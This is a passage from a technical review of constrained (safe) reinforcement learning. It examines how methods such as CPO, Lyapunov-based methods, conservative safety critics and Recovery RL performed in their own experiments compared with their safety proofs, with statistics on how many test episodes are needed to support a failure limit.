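Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO to recover from violations faster and more smoothly. It combines a Lagrange multiplier with a quadratic penalty divided by the squared slope of the cost with respect to the network's weights. This division is meant to make the penalty move the policy a chosen fraction α of the way back to the limit, however steeply the cost changes. The penalty is zero for feasible policies, so it doesn't shift the constrained optimum as an ordinary quadratic penalty would.

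The convergence theorem assumes that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit and that the reward and cost surrogates are smooth with bounded gradients. Under these assumptions, the method takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps to reach a point where, within an error of ε, the combined objective is flat and the surrogate constraint holds. That point may not be even a locally optimal policy, and the constraint applies to the surrogate rather than the true cost.

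A second result guarantees that a small enough step reduces the violation, but only when the violation is above a threshold proportional to 1/α. In the two-route problem, if x itself is the trained parameter, the threshold is 1/α, which is at least 1 because α is at most 1. The largest possible violation is 0.6, so the result guarantees nothing here, and recovery depends on the multiplier. With α = 0.85, the value in the paper's locomotion tasks, the penalty adds 0.51 to the weight on cost at x = 1, so the multiplier has to add more than 0.49 before the robot turns back.

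*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the barrier-based trust region of C-TRPO with a hinge penalty. Each penalised problem is meant to have the same solutions as C-TRPO's update, but this again requires a large enough penalty weight. In practice, the weight rises or falls on a fixed linear schedule. The method deliberately allows unsafe policies during training and aims for a safe one at the end.

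*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards safe actions inside the limit, and this reward gradually turns into a penalty as the policy crosses it. Like IPO's barrier, this term encourages the policy to keep some distance from the limit, but it is still defined beyond the limit.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) addresses the missing convexity for problems that are non-convex in the policy's weights but become convex when written in terms of visits, as in the linear program for small CMDPs. The method uses a quadratic penalty, though according to the paper the hinge is easier to analyse when the functions aren't smooth. Convexity in the visits doesn't automatically carry over to a neural network, because the average of two networks' visits may belong to a policy that no network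 of that size can represent.

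## What the methods' own experiments show

Each method's implementation breaks at least one premise of its safety proof, so its safety has to be tested by experiment. Between 2017 and 2020, the papers that introduced CPO, the Lyapunov methods, conservative safety critics and Recovery RL tested them mostly on simulated robots and compared them with older methods. The new methods usually caused less harm, but many of their policies still broke the limits, and in one task every method finished above the limit.

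### What a handful of training runs can show

All five papers use much the same design. They train each method several times on a task with different random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights and the chance events during training, and plot average results against training time. If ten runs of one method average 8 bumps per episode and ten runs of another average 40, with little variation within each group, the first method very probably has the lower cost on that task, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any theorem.

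Predicting the outcome of the next run is much harder. Even if all ten runs end with a feasible policy, that may be luck. If the true share of infeasible runs is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The last column below gives the largest p for which that chance is still at least 5%.

| Experiment | Runs per method | Infeasible share that a perfect result can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
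| CPO, point robot | 5 | 45% |
| CPO, ant and humanoid | 10 | 26% |
| Lyapunov methods, grid | 20 | 14% |
| Lyapunov methods, simulated robots | 10 | 26% |
| Conservative safety critics | 4 | 53% |
| Recovery RL, simulation | 10 | 26% |
| Recovery RL, surgical robot | 3 | 63% |

Averages can also hide bad runs. If nine runs have a cost of 5 and the tenth has a cost of 55, the average of 10 meets a limit of 10. The same can happen within a single run. In the Lyapunov grid experiments, the networks change after every episode, so an average over several episodes covers several policies. If the costs of those policies alternate between 0 and 10, the average of 5 meets a limit of 5, although half of the policies exceed it.

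Rare failures are even harder to detect. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of getting through 100 test episodes without a failure.

### CPO stayed close to its limits

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on five tasks. In the circle tasks, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. The strip has no walls, so only the cost discourages the robot from leaving. In the gather tasks, the robot collects apples and should avoid bombs.

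| Task | Cost limit | Seeds | Full-length episodes per update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point-Circle | 5 | 5 | about 770 to 1,000 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 5 | about 3,300 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 10 | 200 |

Achiam and colleagues also trained the robots without a constraint, and those robots exceeded the limits. This shows that the limits restricted the most rewarding behaviour, so a method that ignored them would have failed the test.

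In four of the five tasks, the main cost curves show the shaped cost C⁺, which is the true cost plus a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state. A probability can't be negative, so the true cost is never above the shaped cost, however bad the predictor is. If a curve is at the limit, the true cost is at or below the limit, but if a curve is above the limit, the true cost may still be within it. The curves therefore show how well CPO controls the shaped cost, but not how often its policies were infeasible.

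A separate comparison plots the true cost with and without shaping. Without shaping, CPO slightly exceeded the cost limit, and shaping removed most of the excess.

This margin varies a lot between tasks. Achiam and colleagues used the full predicted probability in the circle tasks but multiplied it by 0.01 in Ant-Gather, probably because the limit there is only 0.2. If the predicted probability averaged 1% per step, using it in full would add about 1.8 to the discounted cost of a 500-step episode, nine times the limit. With the multiplier, it would add 0.018, or 9% of the limit.

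Point-Gather is the most direct test, because its curve shows the true cost. It is also the most precise, with a sampling error of only about 0.005, given about 3,300 episodes per update and an average of 0.1 bombs per episode. CPO controlled the average cost well, keeping it almost exactly at the limit. But if individual policies were scattered evenly around the limit, about half of them were slightly infeasible. The result supports the abstract's claim of near-constraint satisfaction, but not the stronger claim in the related work section.

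The humanoid results are less certain. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, an average over 50 episodes is typically off by about 3, which is a lot when the limit is 10.

### Why the multiplier reacted too late

The main baseline was a primal-dual method with the same trust region as CPO. It usually ended with a feasible policy but often exceeded the cost limit during training. In Ant-Circle, it roughly met the constraint until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose sharply.

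The settings help explain the delay. After each update, the multiplier changed by 0.01 times the difference between the cost and the limit. In separate runs on the same task with a fixed penalty, a weight of 1 was too low to restrain the ant and a weight of 5 kept it from learning to earn any reward, so the right weight was presumably in between. If the multiplier starts near zero and the cost stays 50 over the limit, it needs two updates to reach 1 and ten to reach 5. At 200 episodes per update, the ant runs outside the strip for hundreds of episodes before the penalty is large enough.

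Starting the multiplier at a high value doesn't solve the problem. Achiam and colleagues tried 1,000 on the point robot, which kept it safe but could greatly reduce its reward. With a limit of 5, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.05 per update, so it would need at least 20,000 updates to reach zero.

CPO avoids this delay because it calculates a new multiplier for every update. The experiment is good evidence for that part of the design. But Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with only one primal-dual method and tried two learning rates for it, and a more carefully tuned baseline might have done better.

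CPO needed tuning too. Relying entirely on observed costs in the advantage estimates led to unsafe steps, but only on the ant and humanoid, and a blending parameter of 0.92 prevented them nearly as well as the chosen 0.5. Achiam and colleagues found the problem by training policies that behaved unsafely. Those runs, which the published curves don't include, were harmless in a simulator but would cause collisions on a real robot.

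### The Lyapunov grid, with and without exact quantities

In 2018, Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a 25-by-25 grid (625 states). A robot has to reach a goal in as few moves as possible. Each move has a 5% chance of going in a random direction, and each step on an obstacle has a cost of 1. The standard version has obstacles on 30% of the squares and a cost limit of 5.

In the first experiment, on planning, the program knew all the transition probabilities and started from the policy with the lowest cost. The share of obstacles ranged from 0 to 50%, and safe policy iteration found a feasible policy with a good return at every density. Proposition 1 predicts this result because the experiment meets all its premises, so the result mainly confirms that the code is correct.

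Four of the other planning methods, which replace the constraint with a stricter one, stayed feasible but hardly improved on the starting policy. The Lagrangian method was nearly optimal in most settings but began to break the limit as the obstacles became denser, which Chow and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. Linear programming gives the exact optimum, but on the 60-by-60 grid it took over 9,500 seconds, compared with about 1,500 for safe policy iteration.

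Chow and colleagues tested the learned versions, safe DQN and safe DPI, with limits of 1 and 5, and gave the robot either its position or an image of the grid. Their randomised starting policy is not guaranteed to be feasible, so Proposition 1 would not apply even if the networks were perfect.

Even so, the paper describes the learned methods as earning good returns "while guaranteeing safety". The next sentence makes the more accurate claim that once the algorithm finds a safe policy, all its later policies remain safe. This implies that earlier policies were unsafe, and neither the theory nor the experiment limits their number.

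Staying safe after the first safe policy is still a good result. The robot then had the feasible policy that the proof requires as a starting point, and the approximation errors were apparently too small to push the average cost back over the limit. The Lagrangian baseline was more likely to exceed the limit, even though Chow and colleagues had searched extensively for a good multiplier. But the problem was small, with four moves and a few hundred positions, so the networks were trained on most situations many times.

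### Simulated robots with looser limits

In their 2019 paper, Chow and colleagues moved on to continuous actions. They combined their two Lyapunov methods, parameter projection and action projection, with the standard learning algorithms PPO, which learns only from the current policy's data, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which also reuses data from older policies. Each curve averages ten runs.

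Three of the four tasks came from the CPO paper, but the limits were higher:

| Task | Limit in 2017 | Limit in 2019 with PPO | Limit in 2019 with DDPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point-Circle | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 5 | 10 |

In Ant-Gather, the cost is the number of bombs the ant collects, and the map starts with eight. If bombs disappear when collected, no policy can exceed a limit of 10. But Chow and colleagues report that unconstrained agents broke the limits in these tasks, so either the bombs reappear or one of the numbers is wrong. The limits for the point robot are 20 and 40 times looser than before, which makes the results a weaker test of fine control.

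In the fourth task, a simulated two-legged robot has a speed limit. Each episode lasts 200 time steps, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends above the limit. The cost limit is 50, so without discounting the robot may exceed the speed limit for a quarter of the episode.

In these tasks, the Lyapunov methods' costs quickly settled below the limit, while the Lagrangian method's costs fluctuated around it. But in Point-Circle, the Lagrangian method did about as well as the Lyapunov methods with PPO, and with DDPG it earned much more reward but broke the limit more often. Overall, PPO controlled costs better than DDPG. Chow and colleagues suggest that data from older policies make it harder to meet a tight limit, which would explain why they gave DDPG looser limits.

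They also searched over settings for each method, including the use of safeguard updates, and reported the best version, judged by return and a "certain degree of constraint satisfaction". Selecting on constraint satisfaction makes the reported runs look safer than a first attempt on a new task would be. They applied the same criterion to the baselines, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute costs.

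### The navigation task in which every method broke the limit

The same paper has a harder test, in which a simulated robot has to drive to a goal 5 to 10 metres away in a building of 22 by 18 metres, guided by noisy distance measurements. The cost depends on the robot's speed when it is close enough to an obstacle to count as a collision. The limit on this cost is 100, so the robot may touch a wall gently but should not ram it.

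The Lyapunov methods reached the goal within the collision budget more often than the unconstrained and Lagrangian methods did, but every method settled at an average cost above the limit of 100. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation error, the randomness of the task and an "overly-conservative" limit. The last explanation is unconvincing. A strict limit makes a task harder, but a feasible policy must still meet it. If no policy could, the theory did not apply to this task, because it needs a feasible policy to start from.

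It is hard to say how serious the excess was, because the plotted costs must use a different scale from the paper's formula. The formula defines an episode's total cost as the robot's average speed, counting only the steps close to an obstacle, and an indoor robot could never reach 100 on that scale.

This is the widest gap in the five papers between a paper's claims and its plotted results. According to the introduction, the methods ensure that "all intermediate policies are safe to be deployed", apart from approximation errors. In the navigation task, those errors helped make even the final policies infeasible. The conclusion describes the methods as achieving "safe learning" and doesn't mention any violation.

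Chow and colleagues also tested the trained policies in a larger simulated building, 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away. All the methods succeeded less often as the distance grew, but the Lyapunov methods' success rates fell less than the others', and their constraint costs stayed lower. Since none of the policies had trained in that building, this is good evidence that the Lyapunov methods' advantage over the others carries over to new places.

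Finally, Chow and colleagues put an action projection policy on a real Fetch robot in an office. It drove 500 metres in total through narrow corridors and around people, completing 12 tasks five times each. They report that it robustly avoided obstacles and sometimes stood still when it couldn't find a clear path. It also wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped in a way the simulator didn't include.

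The paper gives no collision count or constraint cost for the robot and tests no baseline on it. Even 60 independent runs without a collision could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a collision rate of up to 4.9% per run. The robot's runs were five repetitions of the same 12 tasks, which are probably less informative than runs on 60 different tasks. The experiment shows that a policy trained in simulation can work in a real office, a considerable achievement in 2019, but it provides little evidence of how often the policy would fail.

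### Failures with a limit of zero

In 2020, Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested conservative safety critics on five simulated tasks with four seeds each. A point robot and a car each had to avoid traps. A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of bounds in another. In the fifth task, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The only safety signal was whether the agent had failed. Because walking is difficult, every method started that task with a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

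The conservative method failed less often during training than an unconstrained method, a method with a fixed penalty, one that used 20 critics to measure uncertainty, and CPO. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reported up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or higher reward. CPO and the method with 20 critics also came close to zero failures, but more slowly. Most of the improvement therefore came early in training, when the program also violates its guarantee.

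They then varied the limit. Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning, but even with a limit of zero there were "quite a few failures". Some failures are unavoidable here, because an agent that learns about danger only by failing has to fail at least once. According to the paper, the failure rate dropped below the specified limit after about 500 episodes. This can be literally true only for limits above zero, since a failure rate can't be negative.

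On a real robot, a failure rate of exactly 3% would mean 15 failures in those first 500 episodes. If the rate averaged 10% before it came under control, there would be 50. For the walking robot, each failure is a fall, and the guarantee stated in the abstract, to "provably upper bound the likelihood of catastrophic failures at every training iteration", would not have prevented them.

The limit is uncertain because the main comparison gives it as 0.03, while the full version of the same results in the appendix gives 0.05. A method with a failure rate of 0.04 would meet only the looser limit. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy meets the stricter one would take 99 test episodes with that same policy, even if none of them failed, and the policy keeps changing during training.

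In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave every method 1,000 steps of prior data labelled as safe or unsafe, about two episodes' worth. All the methods then failed less often, and the conservative one improved markedly. An engineer who can collect such data safely may find it more useful than the theorem.

### Recovery RL and its success ratio

Also in 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks with ten seeds each: three navigation tasks, a maze with camera images, and two tasks in which a gripper lifts a block without toppling others. A violation ends the episode. Their main measure is

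(successes so far + 1) / (violations so far + 1)

By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. But the ratio combines successes and violations, which matter separately. An agent with 1 success and no violations scores 2, the same as an agent with 99 successes and 49 violations, though the difference would matter a great deal to an engineer with an expensive robot.

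The separate counts of successes and violations show that the improvement in safety was real. In the basic block-lifting task, Recovery RL with a learned model of the environment had the most successes and the fewest violations. Across the tasks, the older methods often succeeded about as many times as Recovery RL but with many more violations. When two methods succeed about equally often, a ratio of successes to violations that is 20 times higher means about a twentieth of the violations.

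But violations never stopped altogether. The ratio curves have a sawtooth shape because each violation causes a sudden drop. The ratio also doesn't involve the risk threshold ε, so a high score doesn't show that the agent satisfied its constraint, and Thananjeyan and colleagues don't claim that it does.

The violation counts cover only the training after the initial data collection, so they leave out the 363 deliberate violations in the block-lifting data. Recovery RL did much worse without this preparation, though 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. The older methods that use a safety critic had the same data, so comparing them with Recovery RL is fair. The unconstrained method and the simple-penalty method did not use the data.

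The version without a learned model was much worse at lifting blocks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning with a model compensates better for errors in the critic. If so, the quality of the recovery policy can matter as much as the critic's accuracy.

They also trained Recovery RL on a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring its tool to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching the obstacles around it. They ran each method three times and plotted every run instead of an average, so that any bad runs would be visible. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method on the same ratio.

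In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the robot could call a human supervisor when the policy activates, instead of relying on a learned recovery. This would not have helped the surgical robot, because its critic predicted none of the violations.

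## Measurements of the errors that the proofs leave out

A learning curve doesn't show which approximation caused a policy to break its cost limit. Finding the cause requires comparing an estimate with the quantity it replaces, such as a critic's predicted cost with the cost the policy actually incurs. Several groups have made such comparisons, but the most detailed ones measure reward rather than cost.

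### How many episodes it takes to support a failure limit

The error in a sampled failure rate is the easiest to work out, because it needs no experiment. The chance of n failure-free episodes is (1 − p)^n, as it was for training runs, where p is now the probability of failure per episode. For a perfect record to support a failure limit of p at 95% confidence, n has to be about 3/p:

| Limit on the failure probability | Failure-free episodes needed |
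| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.03 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

Most training batches are smaller than this. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that many later papers use, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Its episodes last 1,000 steps, and they trained two of its three robots on batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. Even if none of the 30 fails, the true failure probability could still be 9.5%. The third robot, which has four legs, got 60 episodes per batch, lowering that figure to 4.9%. In the original CPO experiments, only the Point-Gather batches, with about 3,300 episodes each, would be large enough for a limit of 0.001.

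In Safety Gym, supporting a limit of 0.001 for a single policy would take three million steps, almost a third of a training run for the simpler robots. Such a run has about 333 updates, so checking the policy after every update would take about 100 times as much data as training.

These numbers also apply only if the policy never fails during the test. For a limit of 0.03, one failure raises the required number of episodes from 99 to 157. A policy that fails in 2% of episodes is within that limit but has only a 14% chance of completing 99 episodes without a failure. A policy therefore has to be much safer than the limit requires to pass a test of this size reliably.

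Safety Gym experiments usually limit the average cost per episode, often to 25. If costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, the average cost over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5. Reducing the standard error to 1 takes 900 episodes.

### Why the errors do not average out

Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel over a long training run, even if they are equally common, because the program uses the estimates to decide which policy to keep.

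Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the program compares ten candidate policies, each with a true cost of 30. The cost estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5. Each candidate has a 16% chance of an estimate under 25, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten estimates falls under 25. The lowest of the ten averages about 22. A program that picks the policy with the lowest estimate will therefore usually accept one that is 5 over the limit.

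Four times as many episodes would halve the standard deviation and cut the chance from 82% to 21%. But a more thorough search, with 40 candidates, would raise it back up to 60%.

The effect doesn't depend on these numbers. The lowest estimate can't exceed the estimate for the policy with the lowest true cost, so on average it can't exceed that policy's true cost, and it is usually lower. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* states this inequality for cost critics, citing a 1993 paper by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz.

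The example exaggerates the effect in one respect, because CPO evaluates all its candidate updates on the same episodes and their errors are therefore partly shared. A shared error doesn't favour one candidate over another, though it can still make all of them look safer than they are.

Engineers run into the same problem when they choose among saved networks. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* used ten test episodes to choose which network to keep from each training run, then measured that network's safety in a separate evaluation of 1,000 episodes. The second evaluation is essential because a network with ten perfect episodes may still fail 26% of the time, and picking the best of many networks makes such a lucky record more likely. After 1,000 perfect episodes, that figure falls to 0.3%.

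### Gradients and value networks in reward learning

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured several approximation errors in PPO and in trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the method by Schulman and colleagues that CPO builds on. They trained simulated robots to maximize reward without any constraint.

Ilyas and colleagues first looked at the gradient, which the program uses to change the policy's weights. Standard implementations estimate it from about 2,000 steps. The researchers compared these estimates with one from ten million steps, which stood in for the true gradient. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. On a simulated humanoid, the agreement was poor and got worse as training progressed, and the similarity was sometimes zero or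 negative.

The agents kept improving anyway. An update direction only slightly better than random can still raise reward over enough steps. A guarantee that every iterate is safe is harder to meet, because later updates can't undo the collisions that one bad policy has already caused.

CPO's humanoid batches held 50,000 steps, 25 times as many, so its gradient estimates were probably better than these. But cost may be harder to learn from than reward, because the humanoid earns some reward at nearly every step, while a Safety Gym policy at the limit of 25 incurs a cost in only 2.5% of steps, and many of those steps may come from the same few episodes.

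Ilyas and colleagues also tested the critic, or value network, on a simulated two-legged walker. It fitted its training targets well, even on new data, but its predictions were off from the true values by about 50%. This happened because the program builds the targets partly from the previous network's predictions. A low training error therefore doesn't show that the critic is accurate. Even so, the critic helped, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

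They also compared the surrogate objective with the true reward, using a million environment steps to measure the reward at each point. The two roughly agreed early in training. Later, at the usual batch size, policy steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better, which suggests that sampling error was the main cause of the mismatch. PPO's steps still lowered the reward at some points, so more data alone would not fix PPO.

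CPO relies on the same kind of surrogate for cost. If that surrogate is wrong in the same way, a step that lowers the predicted cost may raise the true cost, even when it is a recovery step, whose only purpose is to reduce cost.

### Trust regions hold on average

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues checked whether TRPO and PPO keep successive policies as close together as intended. They trained the same simulated humanoid with TRPO, standard PPO, and a stripped-down PPO without the usual coding refinements. Every 25 updates, they measured the average KL divergence between the old and new policies and the largest ratio of new to old action probabilities.

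TRPO kept the average KL divergence within its bound of 0.07, and the result was much the same on states and actions that the update had not used. Both versions of PPO also kept the average divergence small when well tuned. But with all three methods, the largest ratio of new to old action probabilities went beyond PPO's clipping range.

PPO's clipping can't guarantee that the probability ratios between the new and old policies stay within the clipping range. All the ratios start at 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, and a large step can move some of them far outside the range. Clipping then removes the gradient that would push them further out, but it doesn't bring them back.

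This is fairly good news for CPO, because its bound relies on the average divergence staying small, which seems to hold in practice. But the bound also contains ε, the largest expected cost advantage at any state. Keeping the average divergence small does little to limit ε if the policy changes a lot in a few dangerous states.

Engstrom and colleagues also found that coding details, such as how the program scales rewards and sets the initial weights, affected reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. If two safety methods are tested in different code bases, differences in their results may therefore come as much from the code as from the methods.

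### From reward critics to cost critics

None of these measurements involved a cost limit, and the same error can matter more for cost, because ranking the actions correctly is not enough. If a cost critic halves every value, a Lyapunov method with a limit of 25 could give a policy that already costs 25 another 12.5 units of budget, which would raise the bound on the next policy's cost to 37.5. (Ilyas and colleagues' 50% is an average size of error, which doesn't say whether the predictions were too high or too low.)

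The direction of the error may also change. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that the true value often grows much faster than the critic's predictions while the policy improves, and that giving the critic more training steps per update matters more for reward than enforcing a trust region. A reward critic that lags behind underestimates the reward, which is fairly harmless, but a cost critic that lags behind a rising cost underestimates the cost. Costs tend to rise just when a robot learns to move fast.

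### Cost critics that predict too little

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests the critic's cost estimates in SAC-Lag, a method that uses a Lagrange multiplier. SAC-Lag is off-policy, meaning that it also learns from data that older policies collected. At intervals during training, the experimenters ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both tasks shown, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies often exceeded the cost limit.

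Underestimating the cost is especially harmful here because it can move the multiplier in the wrong direction. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 27 and the predicted cost is 23, the program lowers the weight on cost when it should raise it.

The experimenters then kept the rest of the method but switched to their more cautious estimate, the average prediction of several critics plus twice the standard deviation between them. The estimates became too high instead of too low, and the policies met the limit more often. This is better evidence that underestimation caused the violations than the measurement alone, but it doesn't show whether accurate predictions would have been enough or whether the improvement depended on the extra caution. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also attributes the poor safety of off-policy multiplier methods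 to underestimated costs.

Learning only from the current policy's data doesn't stop critics from underestimating costs. CPO and the multiplier method in which Gao and colleagues found underestimates both learn this way, and both critics' estimates were consistently below averages over 1,000 episodes throughout training.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to the selection effect, but that explanation applies most directly when the critic's training targets assume that the agent takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. CPO's critic instead predicts the cost of the actions that the policy takes, and part of its error may be lag.

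The harm to CPO comes from underestimating cost more in dangerous states than in safe ones. CPO takes the policy's current cost from sampled episodes and uses the critic only to compare actions, so its update would hardly change if the critic were too low by the same amount everywhere. An experiment by Gao and colleagues fits this explanation. Their method adds an extra cost in states that resemble earlier unsafe ones. When they replaced this extra cost with a constant, reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

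### Why CPO missed its limits in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues tested CPO on 18 Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25, and it exceeded the limit on almost all of them. On average, its final excess over the limit was 59% of that of PPO trained without any constraint, compared with 2% for TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier. This reversed the result of the 2017 paper, whose first author, Joshua Achiam, was one of the three who reported the reversal.

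They concluded that approximation errors in CPO appeared to be responsible, and that these tasks were probably harder than the earlier ones. They inferred this without removing the errors one at a time. CPO and TRPO used the same network sizes, batch sizes and kind of trust region, and both estimated cost from sampled episodes, so none of these factors can explain the difference on its own.

The two methods respond differently to an error that keeps recurring. CPO computes a new penalty from scratch at every update. If its forecast is always 10 too low, it aims for a cost of 25 and gets 35. At the next update it measures 35, aims for 25 again, and gets the same result. A Lagrange multiplier keeps rising for as long as the measured cost is too high, so it eventually compensates for the error, whatever the source. This accumulation also causes the slow reaction that made the multiplier method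 look bad in 2017.

Another possible cause is that Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor that had given CPO a safety margin in 2017. They also tuned the methods by hand and used only three training runs per task, and they warn that the results may not reflect each method's best performance.

### Changing one approximation at a time

Few studies of constrained methods vary a single approximation and hold everything else fixed. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) comes closest. Lim and Yoo trained CPO on two navigation tasks modelled on Safety Gym, with a limit of 25 and eight runs per setting. They ran thousands of copies of the simulator at once, each for ten steps per update, and varied the batch size and the method of estimating a policy's cost.

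| Cost estimate | Copies of the simulator | Final cost, point robot | Final cost, car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled costs | 2,000 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Sampled costs | 8,000 | 27.0 | 26.5 |
| Critic's predictions | 2,000 | 29.6 | 28.8 |
| Critic's predictions | 8,000 | 27.8 | 29.8 |

Including the runs with 4,000 copies, the critic led to a higher cost than sampling in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.3, although the differences are often no larger than the variation between runs. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the critic's effect, because the critic's version also averages predictions over the whole episode and compares them with a limit on a different scale.

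Batch size made less difference. Four times as much data should halve the sampling error, yet all the policies in the table stayed above the limit, and in one case the cost rose. So something other than noise in the cost estimate must account for much of the excess. Two candidates are the violation that CPO's trust region permits and errors in the cost advantages.

Lim and Yoo then tightened the limit by a margin calculated mainly from the sampling error. With sampled costs, the average cost fell below 25 in every setting. The policies ended about 11 under the limit with 2,000 copies and about 4 under it with 8,000, because the margin shrinks as the batch grows. With the critic, the average cost still exceeded the limit in three of the six settings. Lim and Yoo note that their margin doesn't cover the critic's errors.

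In a third version, all the copies started their episodes together, so most updates happened without any newly finished episodes. For those updates, the program reused the cost of the last completed episodes, which older policies had produced. Final costs were 55 and 66, more than twice the limit. Starting the copies at different points in the episode also gives each update a more varied batch, so the outdated cost may not explain the whole difference.

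Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of episodes per update for their own method in a two-dimensional navigation task. With 10 episodes, fewer than 0.4% of the policies during training were unsafe, and with 400 none were. This was an easy test for the method, because the policy was built from fixed functions of position instead of a deep network, and there was no critic. They also judged safety with the same kind of sampled estimate that the method uses, which is noisy with only 10 episodes.

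Their comparison with other methods used the same estimators throughout and varied only the update. A simplified CPO produced safe policies 99.9% of the time, while a primal-dual method did so 27% of the time when its multiplier started at zero and 85% when it started at 4. The ranking in Safety Gym was the opposite. One plausible reason is that CPO has an advantage only when its forecasts are accurate, as they may be in such a simple task.

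*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* reports a grid-world experiment in which batches of 8, 24 and 72 made no significant difference to a primal-dual method. A technique for reducing the noise in its gradients didn't help either, and its policies kept swinging above and below the limit. One would expect this if the swings come from the interaction between the policy and the multiplier, which can produce a cycle even with exact costs.

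There is less evidence on linearisation than on the other errors. Belouadah and colleagues give the standard argument that, for small steps, the error shrinks with the square of the step size, but this doesn't establish how large the error is at the step sizes that programs use. Wagner and colleagues found the linear forecast accurate, but they compared it with a surrogate computed from the same samples.

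A more direct test would be feasible in a simulator. After each update, the experimenter could run the new policy for several thousand fresh episodes and compare its average cost with both the linear forecast and the surrogate. The difference between the forecast and the surrogate is the linearisation error. The difference between the surrogate and the measured cost combines the errors from sampling, from the critic and from the change in which states the policy visits. Recomputing the surrogate from a much larger batch of the old policy's episodes would show how much of this second difference comes from sampling.

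## How surveys grade safety claims and how the word safe is used

An engineer who needs a safe method is more likely to look one up in a survey than to measure these errors. Several surveys grade methods for safety, but the grades mean different things. Some depend on how strict the constraint is and others on when it holds. A grade may also describe either the theorem about a method or the program that implements it. A single survey can give one method two different grades.

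### Levels based on the form of the constraint

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines three levels of safety. A constraint has a value c_k at step k, and the robot satisfies the constraint when c_k is zero or less. For the warehouse robot, c_k could be the required clearance minus the actual distance to the nearest shelf.

- Level III, constraint satisfaction guaranteed: c_k ≤ 0 at every step.
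- Level II, constraint satisfaction with probability p: P(c_k ≤ 0) ≥ p at every step.
- Level I, constraint satisfaction encouraged: the program penalises violations, or it limits the expected total cost to d.

Level II can be weaker than it looks, because p applies to each step separately. If p is 0.999 and violations at different steps are independent, the robot has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps. If all the violations fall in the same few episodes, that chance can be as low as 0.1%.

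Level I includes every CMDP with a limit on expected cost, even one that linear programming has solved exactly, so CPO would stay at Level I even if all its estimates were perfect. But the level describes only the form of the constraint, and a strict limit can also meet the definition of a higher level. For example, the limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps that kept the chance of a fall under 1% meets the definition of Level II, with p = 0.99.

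Methods at Levels II and III usually start from a model of the robot's dynamics and assume, for example, a bound on disturbances, while Level I methods usually need no such model. A method's high level can still be based on a theorem that doesn't hold for the program as implemented. Some Level II methods learn the dynamics with Gaussian processes and plan several steps ahead. Brunke and colleagues warn that the approximations that make this fast enough for a real robot can lead to constraint violations.

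### What "provably safe" requires

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar division into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. It reserves "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees during both training and operation, which excludes methods that verify a policy only after training.

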